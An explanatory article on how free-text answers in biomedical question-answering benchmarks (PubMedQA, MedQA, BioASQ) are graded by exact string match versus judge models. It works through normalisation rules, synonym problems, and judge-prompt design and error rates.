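# Exact match and judge-model scoring of free-text answers in biomedical question answering

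## The three benchmarks and the two ways of grading them

In biomedical question answering, a computer system answers questions about medicine and the life sciences, using either research papers supplied with the question or what it learned in training. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each stored with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. Grading is simple when a system picks from a short list of options, but when it answers in its own words, a person or program has to decide whether the answer matches the reference, and the accuracy figure depends on that decision.

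Two automatic graders are in common use. Exact match (EM) accepts a response only if its string equals a reference answer, usually after normalisation, which removes small differences in features such as case and punctuation. A judge model is a language model that evaluators prompt to decide whether another model's response is correct, normally with the reference answer included in the prompt.

Exact match and a judge model can grade the same answer differently. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) includes the question "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?", with the reference answer "yes". Statins are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often follows this operation. Suppose a model reads the accompanying abstract, in which 16% of the statin group developed the condition against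 33% of the other patients, and replies: "Statin treatment before bypass surgery appears to lower the rate of atrial fibrillation afterwards." The reply is correct, but exact match rejects it because it is not identical to "yes". A looser rule that searched the reply for the word "yes" would reject it too. A judge model given the question, the reference answer and the reply has enough information to accept it.

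Over a whole benchmark, cases like this add up to a grading gap, which is judge-model accuracy minus exact-match accuracy on the same responses, in percentage points. This gap is easy to confuse with a format effect, a change in accuracy caused by asking the question differently, for example by removing the answer options. If an evaluator removes the options and introduces a judge model at the same time, the change in accuracy combines both effects, and the totals alone cannot show how much each contributed.

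### PubMedQA

PubMed is the main search engine for biomedical articles. Jin, Dhingra and their co-authors found around 760,000 PubMed articles with a question for a title. About 120,000 of these had a structured abstract, with separate sections for methods, results and so on. The conclusion of such an abstract gives the researchers' own answer to the question in the title. Each PubMedQA item has four parts: the question, the abstract without its conclusion, the conclusion (the "long answer", about 43 words on average), and a one-word summary of the conclusion ("yes", "no" or "maybe").

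The team considered having systems write the conclusion as free text but used a three-way label instead, because writing styles vary so much that the free-text task would be extremely hard.

Two medical students labelled 1,000 items. One could see the conclusion while labelling, and the other had to reason from the rest of the abstract. They discussed the items they disagreed on and dropped any they could not agree about. Half of the 1,000 items form the test set. Another 61,200 items have no label, and a simple rule generated labels from article titles for 211,300 more, for use in training. The reference answer for grading is therefore the students' one-word reading of the article's conclusion.

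The official metrics are accuracy and macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one label, and macro-F1 averages it equally over the three labels, so the rare "maybe" counts as much as the common "yes". Because 55.2% of labels are "yes", a program that always answers "yes" gets 55.2% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 24%.

The original experiments did not use string comparison. The best system was a version of BioBERT, a language model pre-trained on biomedical text. It assigned a probability to each of the three labels, and its answer was the label with the highest probability. It reached 68.1% accuracy, against 78.0% for a single human annotator. Evaluators who prompt a text-generating model instead have to convert its output into a label. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM PubMedQA* page, which publishes results from a large suite of medical evaluations, scores each response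 1 or 0 by exact match.

### MedQA

A different group, whose first author is also named Jin, built MedQA from medical licensing exams. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 questions in English from the United States, 34,251 in simplified Chinese from mainland China and 14,123 in traditional Chinese from Taiwan. The American part, which is the relevant one here, follows the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and has a test set of 1,273 questions. The items come from real exams and mock tests freely available online, so the reference answer is the option the exam source marked as right. To stay within fair use, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each American question, which left four.

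Some questions ask for a single fact. Others describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis, the next test or the best treatment. One describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination after unprotected sex, white blood cells in his urine and a negative culture. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*, and the first is correct. The reference answer has two forms, the letter A and the name of the bacterium. A model answering in free text might give either one, or "C. trachomatis", or "chlamydial urethritis".

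MedQA's official metric is accuracy. The best system of 2020 scored 36.7% on the American questions. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, and found a mean accuracy of 78.4% on MedQA across models of all sizes.

An evaluator can also score MedQA without a written answer by using log-likelihood scoring, in which software reads the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable option as the answer. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* on questions they wrote about an imaginary organ in MedQA's four-option format. The resulting score involves neither exact match on a written response nor a judge model, so it cannot replace either score in a comparison of the two grading methods.

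### BioASQ Task B

BioASQ is an annual competition, started with European Union funding, in which research teams build systems to answer newly released biomedical questions. Task B is its question-answering track. *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering* (Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues, 2015) describes the first round, held in 2013, which had 29 development and 282 test questions. The collection has grown every year since. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,729 training questions from earlier rounds and 280 new test questions: 65 yes/no, 71 factoid, 71 list and 73 summary.

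A factoid question calls for one entity, such as a gene or a disease, and a list question for several. Summary questions have no short answer. For the other three types BioASQ keeps two reference answers side by side. The "exact answer" is the bare "yes" or "no", name or list of names; the "ideal answer" is a paragraph that one specialist might write for another. (An exact answer in this sense is a kind of reference answer, and has nothing to do with the exact-match rule.)

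Biomedical specialists write all the questions and answers in BioASQ. Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023), in *BioASQ-QA*, count 21 contributors from European universities, hospitals and research institutes. An expert writes a question that came up in their own work, searches PubMed, marks the passages that answer it, and then writes the exact and ideal answers from those passages, not from personal experience. For an entity with several names, the expert adds as many synonyms as possible.

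An expert's two reference answers to the same question can disagree. Tsatsaronis and his co-authors give an example of a list question that asks for the genes most commonly related to craniosynostosis, the early fusion of a baby's skull bones. The expert's paragraph mentions mutations in NELL-1, but the list, as printed, omits that gene. A system that returned NELL-1 would lose marks when graded against the list, even though the paragraph supports including it.

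BioASQ's official metric depends on the question type. Its *Evaluation Framework Specifications* originally set accuracy for yes/no questions, but *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) records that the organisers replaced it with macro-F1 from the sixth edition. BioASQ scores factoid questions by mean reciprocal rank, which rewards a system for placing a correct name near the top of a short ranked list, and list questions by F1 over the names returned. The official scores for ideal answers come from experts, who rate each paragraph for precision, recall, repetition and readability. The experts also read the names that competing systems submit and add any valid synonyms they had missed, so the initial scores are provisional.

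| Benchmark | Size | Source of the reference answers | Form of answer | Official metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 1,000 labelled items, 500 of them for testing | Two medical students; long answers from the articles' authors | Yes, no or maybe | Accuracy and macro-F1 |
| MedQA (US part) | 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them for testing | Exam sources | One of four options | Accuracy |
| BioASQ Task B (2026) | 5,729 training and 280 test questions | Biomedical experts | Yes or no; one name; several names; a paragraph | Macro-F1; mean reciprocal rank; F1; expert ratings |

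### Prose in place of a label

Of these tasks, only BioASQ's factoid, list and paragraph answers require a system to compose text. PubMedQA, MedQA and BioASQ's yes/no questions have fixed sets of two to four permitted answers, so in principle grading them should require no judgment.

In practice, models do not always keep to the permitted answers. In early runs on multiple-choice questions, Warner and colleagues noticed that their grader marked correct choices wrong when they were badly formatted. Small models and models fine-tuned on medical text formatted answers worst, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models in the comparison, also sometimes wrote a paragraph when prompted for a concise answer. The team switched to a more tolerant string rule that accepts the letter, the option's text or both. This is still string matching, so "exact match" can cover rules of very different strictness.

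The same thing happens when the answer is a name. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a study of automated error analysis, includes a BioASQ response that named the correct software tools but put details between them. The response failed even though the metric was more lenient than exact match, requiring only that the reference answer appear in the response as one continuous string. An answer from BioASQ's own experts would also fail exact match. Their ideal answer to the question of whether the molecule miR-21 is related to carcinogenesis opens with "Yes" and goes on for two more sentences, so it does not equal the exact answer "yes".

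### Where the two graders came from

Exact match was made for extractive reading comprehension, in which a system answers a question by marking a stretch of a given passage. Comparing strings is a fair test for this task because the reference answer and the response both come from the same passage, so there are few ways to be right. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a dataset of over 100,000 such questions, scored systems by exact match and by a second measure that gives partial credit for shared words. Even on this task, exact match was imperfect. People who answered the SQuAD questions scored only 77.0% by exact match, mostly because they marked slightly different stretches of text, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

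A year later, *Quasar* (2017) applied the same rule to free-form answers and reported that human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the reference answer was "zero". The paper called the metric far from perfect but suggested that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful. That depends on every system having about the same share of its correct answers marked wrong because of their wording.

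That assumption does not hold for models that generate text. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, graded 12 systems' answers to 301 general-knowledge questions by exact match, by a judge model and by hand. DPR, a system that extracts its answers from retrieved passages, scored 45.9% by exact match, 55.1% by the judge and 58.8% by hand. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6%, 77.1% and 71.4% when it answered without worked examples. The judge's score was 9.2 points higher than exact match for DPR and 64.5 points higher for InstructGPT. InstructGPT ranked last of the 12 by exact match but joint fourth by hand grading.

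The judge's figure for InstructGPT is also wrong, but in the other direction, at 5.7 points above the human figure. The judge was InstructGPT itself, and it accepted 30 long answers that the human graders had rejected for containing unsupported claims. GPT-4 accepted nine such answers when it was the judge. None of these questions was medical, so the sizes of these errors do not carry over to PubMedQA, MedQA or BioASQ, though judges may make the same kind of error there.

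Judge models became more widely accepted that same year through *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Those preferences were between chatbot replies, so the result is weak evidence that judge models would agree with people on the narrower question of whether a medical answer matches a reference answer.

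Medical evaluators adopted judge models for practical reasons. Warner and colleagues note that human graders are expensive and that word-overlap scores fail on abbreviations and synonyms, which are common in medicine. They use judge models, usually two per task, to grade open-ended tasks and string rules to grade multiple-choice ones. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports both exact-match and judge-based accuracy for free-text answers, because a correct answer may not match the reference string. In 2026, BioASQ's organisers used a judge model alongside word-overlap scores in a separate track on summarising clinical cases, but the official measures for Task B still rely on lists of accepted names and on the experts' own reading of the answers.

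## Exact match: what string comparison accepts and rejects

In exact match scoring, a program extracts the final answer from each response, normalises it and the reference answer, compares the two strings, and averages the results over all the questions. To allow for more than one correct wording, the grader can use an alias list of accepted synonyms and spellings for each question.

Let *r* be the response to a question, *A* the alias list, *e* extraction and *n* normalisation. The response scores 1 if *n*(*e*(*r*)) = *n*(*a*) for at least one name *a* in *A*, and 0 otherwise. The exact-match figure is the percentage of questions whose responses score 1, and it depends on the choices evaluators make at each step.

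### The four steps

Answers are easiest to extract when the prompt asks for something a program can find. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of bias in medical question answering, prompted models to output only an option letter in square brackets. Its pattern-matching program found a letter 99.2% of the time for one medical model and up to 100% for several larger models.

Looser responses need more rules. The program in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) gives priority to explicit statements such as "The correct answer is D" over weaker clues, such as a letter at the start of the response, and returns an error if the clues conflict. Warner and colleagues use a longer sequence for the multiple-choice questions in Medmarks. Their grader looks for:

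1. a bare letter;
2. a letter in front of the option's text;
3. an answer near a phrase such as "the answer is";
4. a letter near the end of the response, with no negation such as "not C";
5. the option's full text in the first or last sentence, again with no negation nearby.

Even this sequence misses a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph.

The usual normalisation rules come from the official scoring script for SQuAD, which Hugging Face hosts. The script converts both strings to lower case, deletes punctuation, removes the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. These rules suit general English better than biomedical names. They help by matching "IL-6" with "IL6" (an immune signalling protein), since both become "il6". But they also turn "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis" by removing the "A" as an article, and "1.5" into "15" by deleting the decimal point.

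Other benchmarks normalise differently. VQA, a benchmark of questions about images, keeps decimal points, converts number words to digits and replaces hyphens with spaces, according to its *Results Format Overview*. Under those rules "IL-6" becomes "il 6" and no longer matches "il6". A grader that lower-cases everything also cannot distinguish gene aliases that differ only in letter case. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) describes a model that made this error when asked about "GalNAc-T4", an alias of the gene POC1B-GALNT4. The model ignored case, matched the alias to "GALNAC-T4" and returned a different gene, GALNT4.

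The SQuAD script compares the response with every reference answer and keeps the best result. BioASQ treats factoid questions similarly. According to *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026), strict accuracy counts an answer as correct if the system's top-ranked name matches any accepted synonym.

Evaluators disagree about whether the average should include responses from which the program could extract no answer. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, counts them as wrong under the institute's *Scoring Policy*. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a benchmark of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, leaves them out. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the score of one model, Claude Fable 5, from 82.2% to 81.0%.

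### Raw equality, containment, option letters and token F1

Several other rules compare strings, and evaluators do not always say which one they used. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists separate functions for an exact match, a match at the end of the response, a match anywhere in the response, an option letter, and word overlap.

Raw equality is exact match without normalisation. It rejects "Yes." when the reference answer is "yes", because of the capital letter and the full stop.

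Containment accepts a response if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so it can credit a full sentence without an extraction step. A plain substring test accepts "chromosome 21" when the reference is "chromosome 2". A whole-word test avoids this error. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models answer questions in conversation, used whole-word containment in both directions, so a response also passed if it appeared inside the reference. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) calls containment "fuzzy matching" and reserves "exact matching" for a comparison with one label and "alias matching" for a comparison with several.

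Option-letter matching compares only the letter of the chosen option. It suits MedQA and avoids the problem of synonyms. It still depends on extracting the letter from the response, and a model may write out the option's text instead.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. After normalisation, precision *P* is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response. The score is their harmonic mean:

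F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Kamath, Grau and Ma (2018) give an example in *An Adaption of BIOASQ Question Answering dataset for Machine Reading systems*. A BioASQ question asks which calcium channels ethosuximide, an epilepsy drug, targets. The reference answer is "T-type calcium channels", and a system returned "T-type calcium". Exact match gives this response 0. Token F1 gives it 0.8, because both of its words occur in the reference (precision 1) and two of the reference's three words occur in the response (recall 2/3).

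Token F1 also gives partial credit to wrong answers. "L-type calcium channels" names a different kind of channel from the reference answer, but it scores 0.67 because two of its three words match. Token F1 counts words within one answer, unlike PubMedQA's macro-F1 and BioASQ's F1 for list questions.

### Nine hard answers

The table below applies the SQuAD script's normalisation to nine responses, each with a single reference answer. Containment here means that the reference appears in the response as whole words. The "TFEB" pair comes from Kamath and colleagues, the "CRBN" pair from *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026), and the chromosome pair from *CaresAl at BioCreative IX Track 1* (Abdel-Salam, Adewunmi and Abayomi, 2025). The other pairs are made up.

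| What differs | Reference answer | Response | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | Transcription factor EB (TFEB) | TFEB | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | 0.40 |
| Brand name for a generic drug | adalimumab | Humira | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | 0 |
| Gene symbol for a protein | cereblon | CRBN | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | 0 |
| Greek letter and hyphen | interferon-γ | interferon gamma | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | 0 |
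| Unit | 1.5 g | 1500 mg | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | 0 |
| Decimal point | 1.5 g | 15 g | No | Accepts | Accepts | 1.00 |
| More specific answer | Chromosome 2 | Chromosome 2p13 | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | 0.50 |
| Answer inside a sentence | T-type calcium channels | Ethosuximide blocks T-type calcium channels. | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | 0.75 |
| Negated mention | T-type calcium channels | L-type channels, not T-type calcium channels | No | Rejects | Accepts | 0.67 |

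Exact match rejects all seven correct responses and accepts a tenfold error in a dose. Raw string equality would catch the dose error but would also reject the seven correct responses. Containment accepts the full sentence, but it also accepts the negated mention. No cut-off on token F1 would separate the correct responses from the wrong ones, because the negated mention scores higher than six of the seven correct responses and the wrong dose gets a perfect score. These are hard cases rather than a sample, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

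"Interferon gamma" scores 0, even though both strings contain "interferon", because the script deletes the reference's hyphen without leaving a space, which fuses the reference into the single word "interferonγ". Number-matching rules can solve some of the problems with quantities, but their designers must decide which symbols to ignore and how much error to allow. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* documentation, the software's numeric option removes currency symbols and thousands separators but keeps the percent sign, because "60%" is ambiguous. When Warner and colleagues used questions from MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, to train a model, they accepted decimal results within 5% of the reference but required exact dates and clinical scores.

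The standard weakness of containment is that it accepts answers that mention the reference only to reject it. *Not One Belief* gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which passes when the reference is Edward Hopper. The study searched most models' answers for negating words and used a language model to read Mistral's long answers in full. Its two-way rule would accept "TFEB" in the table, but also the vague answer "calcium channels" when the reference is "T-type calcium channels".

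### Three causes of false rejection

When exact match rejects a correct answer, the cause is usually extraction, naming or granularity. Each calls for a different remedy.

An extraction failure occurs when the program compares the wrong piece of text. Abdel-Salam and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to answer questions about diseases, genes and chemicals. Its output often restated the question or added an explanation. For a question about a risk factor that ectopic pregnancy shares with gastrointestinal diseases, the output was a full sentence ending in "pelvic inflammatory disease (PID)". The team added a second prompt for the model to extract the short answer from its own response, and used the long response if three attempts failed.

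Their best version still scored only 0.2 out of 1 by exact match on 1,000 test questions. After they refined the prompt and added light post-processing, the score rose to 0.49 in an unofficial test. Part of that rise may come from formatting, because a new prompt changes both what the model writes and what the program can extract.

Extraction errors can also raise a model's score or select an answer that is rejected later in the response. In the same study, one response to a question about the protein aggregates in familial British dementia opens with amyloid-β peptides but then states that they are not associated with this disease. A program that extracted the opening phrase would grade the rejected answer.

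A naming failure occurs when the response uses a correct name that is missing from the alias list. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weaving Multi-Source Evidence for Biomedical Reasoning* that the same biomedical concept can appear as an abbreviation, a synonym, a database identifier or an official term, so the risk is high in this field. Abdel-Salam and her co-authors found "2", "Chr.2" and "2 chromosome" where the expected answer was "Chromosome 2".

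Exact matching can lower scores greatly in some fields and only slightly in others. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* describes using language models to collect data about two classes of drug that work by destroying proteins. The records were graded first by a model that recognised synonyms and then by exact string comparison. Under exact matching, the records kept F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.88 at one level of detail, but the scores fell to 0.08 and 0.40 at another because valid variants of the names of laboratory tests and cell lines were rejected. These scores are for database records rather than answers to questions, but BioASQ's factoid questions ask for the same kind of string.

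A longer alias list lets exact match accept more names for the same answer, but someone has to write the list. Kamath and colleagues examined 619 factoid questions from BioASQ's training data. For 205 of them (33%), the supplied passages answered the question but did not contain the reference answer's exact string. Exact match would reject a correct answer copied from those passages. BioASQ partly fixes this problem by adding synonyms later.

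A granularity failure occurs when the response is broader or narrower than the reference. The same researchers describe a question about which disease the drug delamanid can treat. The reference answer is "tuberculosis", and a system returned "MDR-TB" (multidrug-resistant tuberculosis). The passage supports the narrower answer, and anyone with MDR-TB has tuberculosis, but the strings differ. *PoTRE* (2026), which compares exact match with a judge model, includes a similar case in which the response is "Aspergillosis" and the reference is "Fungal infection".

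An alias list cannot fully handle answers that are broader or narrower than the reference answer, because whether to accept them depends on the question. "Chromosome 2p13" names a region of chromosome 2, so it answers a question about which chromosome carries a gene, but "chromosome 2" does not answer a question about the region. A narrower answer also makes an extra claim, which may be false. "Aspergillosis" is a wrong diagnosis if the patient has a different fungal infection.

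Epstein tested how many failed matches normalisation alone could fix. Models had failed some of his free-text questions even when the prompt included the rule that gave the answer. He read the responses and found that many were correct but differed from the reference in wording or formatting, such as "the entire limb" for "entire_limb", or "2–6" with a long dash instead of a hyphen. There were 107 such failures across nine of these questions. Normalising letter case, underscores, dashes and leading articles turned only 25 of them into matches. Most of the others were paraphrases.

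Epstein then gave the models a list of options for the nine questions and ran them again, still grading by exact match. The number of failures fell from 107 to 16. He could not tell how much of the improvement came from removing the penalty for wording, which would be a correction to the grading, and how much was a format effect, since recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing one.

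### The case for strict matching

Despite these errors, some evaluators prefer string comparison to a judge model because it costs almost nothing to run and the same code always gives the same result on the same responses. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports exact match and token F1 as "fully reproducible" measures. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026) similarly defends fixed extraction rules for an image-based medical benchmark, arguing that they keep results reproducible across runs and models.

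Exact match is repeatable, but it can repeat a wrong grade. Luo and colleagues use a judge model for their main results because string overlap understates correctness, especially for models that write long answers. Grades can also be wrong because the reference answer is out of date. One question in Epstein's benchmark is about how long a teenager should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Its reference answer came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline changed in 2020. Exact match therefore failed 19 of 28 models for giving the current rule and passed eight for giving the old one. The error was easy to fix because exact match is simple. Epstein corrected the reference and regraded the stored responses to the plain question without running any model again.

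Exact match is also more stable over time, since a string-matching script from ten years ago still runs and gives the same grades. A judge model usually belongs to a company that can update or withdraw it, and evaluators also change judges to save money. Warner and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini as the judge for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, because the older model was slow and expensive. Scores from the two judges may not be comparable.

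Evaluators also revise their string rules. When Epstein replaced the free-text questions with lists of options, every model's score rose, by between 0.3 and 4.8 points, and he warns readers not to compare scores from before and after the change. An evaluator can keep the old script and grade new responses with it, which is often impossible with a judge model that a company has withdrawn. An evaluator can do much the same with a saved copy of an open-weight judge.

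Defenders also value strict matching because persuasive writing cannot influence it, whereas the judge in Kamalloo and colleagues' study accepted unsupported claims. *Not One Belief* set an accuracy standard for its judge model before the experiment and kept containment as its main measure when the judge failed to meet that standard. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) recommends substring matching as a stricter and less variable check on a judge's scores.

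This argument is strong for exact match but much weaker for containment. A response that lists five possible diagnoses passes a containment test if any one of them is the reference answer, so containment also favors long answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) includes an answer about who wrote *The Great Gatsby* that opens with Ernest Hemingway but could still pass because it contains "F. Scott Fitzgerald". In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) conclude that string rules accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, and use a judge model to compare names such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

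Strict matching also tests whether a model follows instructions, which matters when another program will read the output. If hospital software requires a single drug code, it may be unable to use a paragraph that contains the right code, and a grader that accepts the paragraph would overstate how well the system works.

In a benchmark of medical knowledge, the same strictness produces a score that combines medical knowledge with the ability to follow a format. Models fine-tuned on medical text formatted answers poorly in Medmarks, so a strict rule could rank such a model below a general one that knows less medicine. Evaluators can distinguish the two kinds of failure by recording why each response failed. UK AISI's software does this for its extraction-based graders. It still marks a response without the required pattern as wrong, but logs it with a separate code for an invalid format.

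## Judge models: how one model grades another's answer

A judge model compares meanings instead of strings, so it can accept "TFEB" or "1500 mg" without an alias list. However, the judge's own mistakes also affect the score.

To grade a response, a script fills a template with the question, the reference answer, the response and some rules for comparing them, then sends the resulting prompt to the judge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the verdict on question *i* as

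*v*ᵢ = LLM(*q*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)

where *q* is the question, *r* the reference answer and *c* the candidate response. If "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, judge-model accuracy over *N* questions is

100 × (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *N*

Judge models and exact match both score each response 1 or 0, so an evaluator can subtract one method's score from the other's to get the grading gap.

### The prompt and the verdict

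*MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark of long medical conversations, has a compact judge prompt for short answers. The prompt limits the judge to the question, the reference answer and the response. A correct response gets 1. A response gets 0 if it is false, unsupported or so incomplete that it becomes wrong, or if it merely states that the question cannot be answered. The judge can grade several responses in one call, so it must return one score per question identifier in JSON, a format that programs can read.

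Other prompts define a match more closely. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary judge for short answers about radiology images, and its prompt allows small differences in phrasing if the core meaning is the same. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a more detailed grading form for general-knowledge questions. The form counts aliases, abbreviations, spelling variants and the same quantity in other units as equivalent, and accepts a more specific answer if it is consistent with the reference. A judge that applied the form's rules properly would accept all seven correct responses that exact match rejected in the table of hard cases.

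The script then has to extract the verdict from the judge's reply by string matching, and a simple search for "correct" would also match "incorrect". Prompts therefore specify a fixed output format, such as a single digit in the radiology prompt or one word in the prompts given to 13 judge models in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024).

Some replies still contain no usable verdict. *Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge biomedical answers. On average, 3.6% of its replies were invalid after one kind of training and 1.6% after another. A prompt can also let the judge abstain. In the study by Feng and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score between 8% and 13% of answers under three such prompts.

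As with failed extractions, the score depends on how the evaluator treats missing verdicts. If a judge accepts 400 of 500 responses and gives no verdict on 50, accuracy is 80.0% if the missing verdicts are counted as wrong and 88.9% if they are excluded.

### Equivalence, correctness and quality

The word "correct" means different things in different judge prompts. A judge may assess whether the response means the same as the reference (equivalence), whether it is true by current medical knowledge (correctness), or whether it would serve a reader well (quality). Exact match is a crude test of equivalence. If the judge assesses correctness or quality instead, the gap between its score and the exact-match score reflects a different standard as well as a more flexible reading of the wording.

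*PubMed Reasoner* (2026) uses a judge prompt that assesses only quality. The judge sees a PubMedQA-style question and two answers, with no reference answer, and scores each answer from 1 to 5 for sound reasoning, use of evidence, clinical relevance and trustworthiness. Quality is also harder to agree on than accuracy. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-care questions, a judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more closely on accuracy than on completeness.

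Three awkward responses separate the standards:

| Response | Equivalent to the reference? | Medically correct? | Good answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, but the reference is wrong or outdated | No | Yes | Probably |
| Gives the reference answer and adds a harmful error | Yes, on the point asked | Only in part | No |
| True, but vaguer than the reference | No | Yes, as far as it goes | Depends on the detail needed |

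Feng and his co-authors give an example of an outdated reference. The question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and the reference list has only Cleveland. A binary judge given only that list gave the correct response, Columbus, a score of 0. Medical references also go out of date, as Epstein found. In *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026), a medical expert reviewed 150 questions from a collection of French medical exams and marked nine as having wrong answers and seven as outdated. Even a judge that compared answers with the reference perfectly would mark correct answers to those 16 questions as wrong. PubMedQA's labels carry a related risk, since later research may contradict the article behind each one.

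To illustrate the harmful addition, suppose a question asks which antibiotic treats chlamydia and the reference is "doxycycline". The response is "Doxycycline, which is safe in late pregnancy", but doctors normally avoid the drug at that stage. Feng and his co-authors' form would give this response full marks because it penalises false statements only about the thing the question asks. The rubric in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, gives 0 to any response with a factual error that could harm the patient. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on whether the aim is to test the model's knowledge of the drug or whether a patient could safely rely on the answer.

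Vague answers produce the widest spread of marks. If the reference is "T-type calcium channels" and the response is "calcium channels", the MedLoCoMo prompt allows 0 or 1, depending on whether the judge treats the omission as serious. ThReadMed-QA gives half credit to content that is correct but too generic to act on. Feng and his co-authors' form gives a less precise answer 0.85 when the retrieved evidence does not settle the matter. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician and a judge model differed on only seven of 200 diagnoses, mostly over how specific the diagnosis had to be.

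### Why a rubric score is not an accuracy

For free-form PubMedQA answers, Zhu and colleagues replaced the binary verdict with a 1-to-10 scale. A 10 means a perfect match in meaning, and a 7 means the response has the right core message and conclusion but may omit secondary details. A 5 means it mixes agreement with contradiction, and a 1 means it offers nothing valid. The team averaged the scores and reported the result out of 100.

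With a plain prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 80.60% on multiple-choice PubMedQA and 91.23 on the free-form version. The 10.63-point difference does not measure a gap in grading, because the model gave different responses in the two formats and because 80.60% is a share of questions while 91.23 is an average mark. With a prompt to reason step by step, the model's multiple-choice accuracy rose to 83.30%, but its free-form score fell to 83.59. The rubric deducts marks for irrelevant or wordy material, which may partly explain the fall.

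An average score does not show how many responses were correct. Nine responses that all score 7 have the same average as nine of which six score 10 and three score 1. If a response needs at least 7 to count as correct, the first set has an accuracy of 100% and the second 67%. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers the first set's accuracy to 0% and leaves the second's unchanged.

A scale that starts at 1 also gives wrong answers some credit. Bazoge also used a 1-to-10 judge and rescaled the scores to be out of 100, so the lowest possible score was 10. A baseline that only copied the opening words of each question scored 10.06. Almost none of those answers could be correct, so its accuracy would have been close to zero.

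An evaluator can turn rubric marks into an accuracy by choosing a pass mark in advance and calculating the share of responses that reach it. This accuracy depends on the pass mark, but the evaluator can compare it with exact match on the same responses. Readers cannot calculate it from a published average of the rubric marks.

### How judges make mistakes

Judges are much better at spotting a wrong answer than an incomplete one. Thakur and colleagues compared judges with human graders on questions from the TriviaQA benchmark and sorted the errors in 900 outputs of a weak model by hand. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong entity but only 33.9% of those that were incomplete. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%. Medical questions give judges many chances to make this mistake, such as accepting "hepatitis" for "hepatitis A".

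The same team estimated how lenient judges are when they fail to apply the criteria. Their model assumes that a judge grades properly with probability *P*c and otherwise replies "correct" with probability *P*+. For GPT-4 Turbo, they estimated *P*c at 0.87 and *P*+ at 0.69. These estimates imply that it would accept about 9% of wrong responses (0.13 × 0.69), which is its false acceptance rate, and reject about 4% of correct ones (0.13 × 0.31). Some weaker judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question, and some rejected word-for-word copies of the reference.

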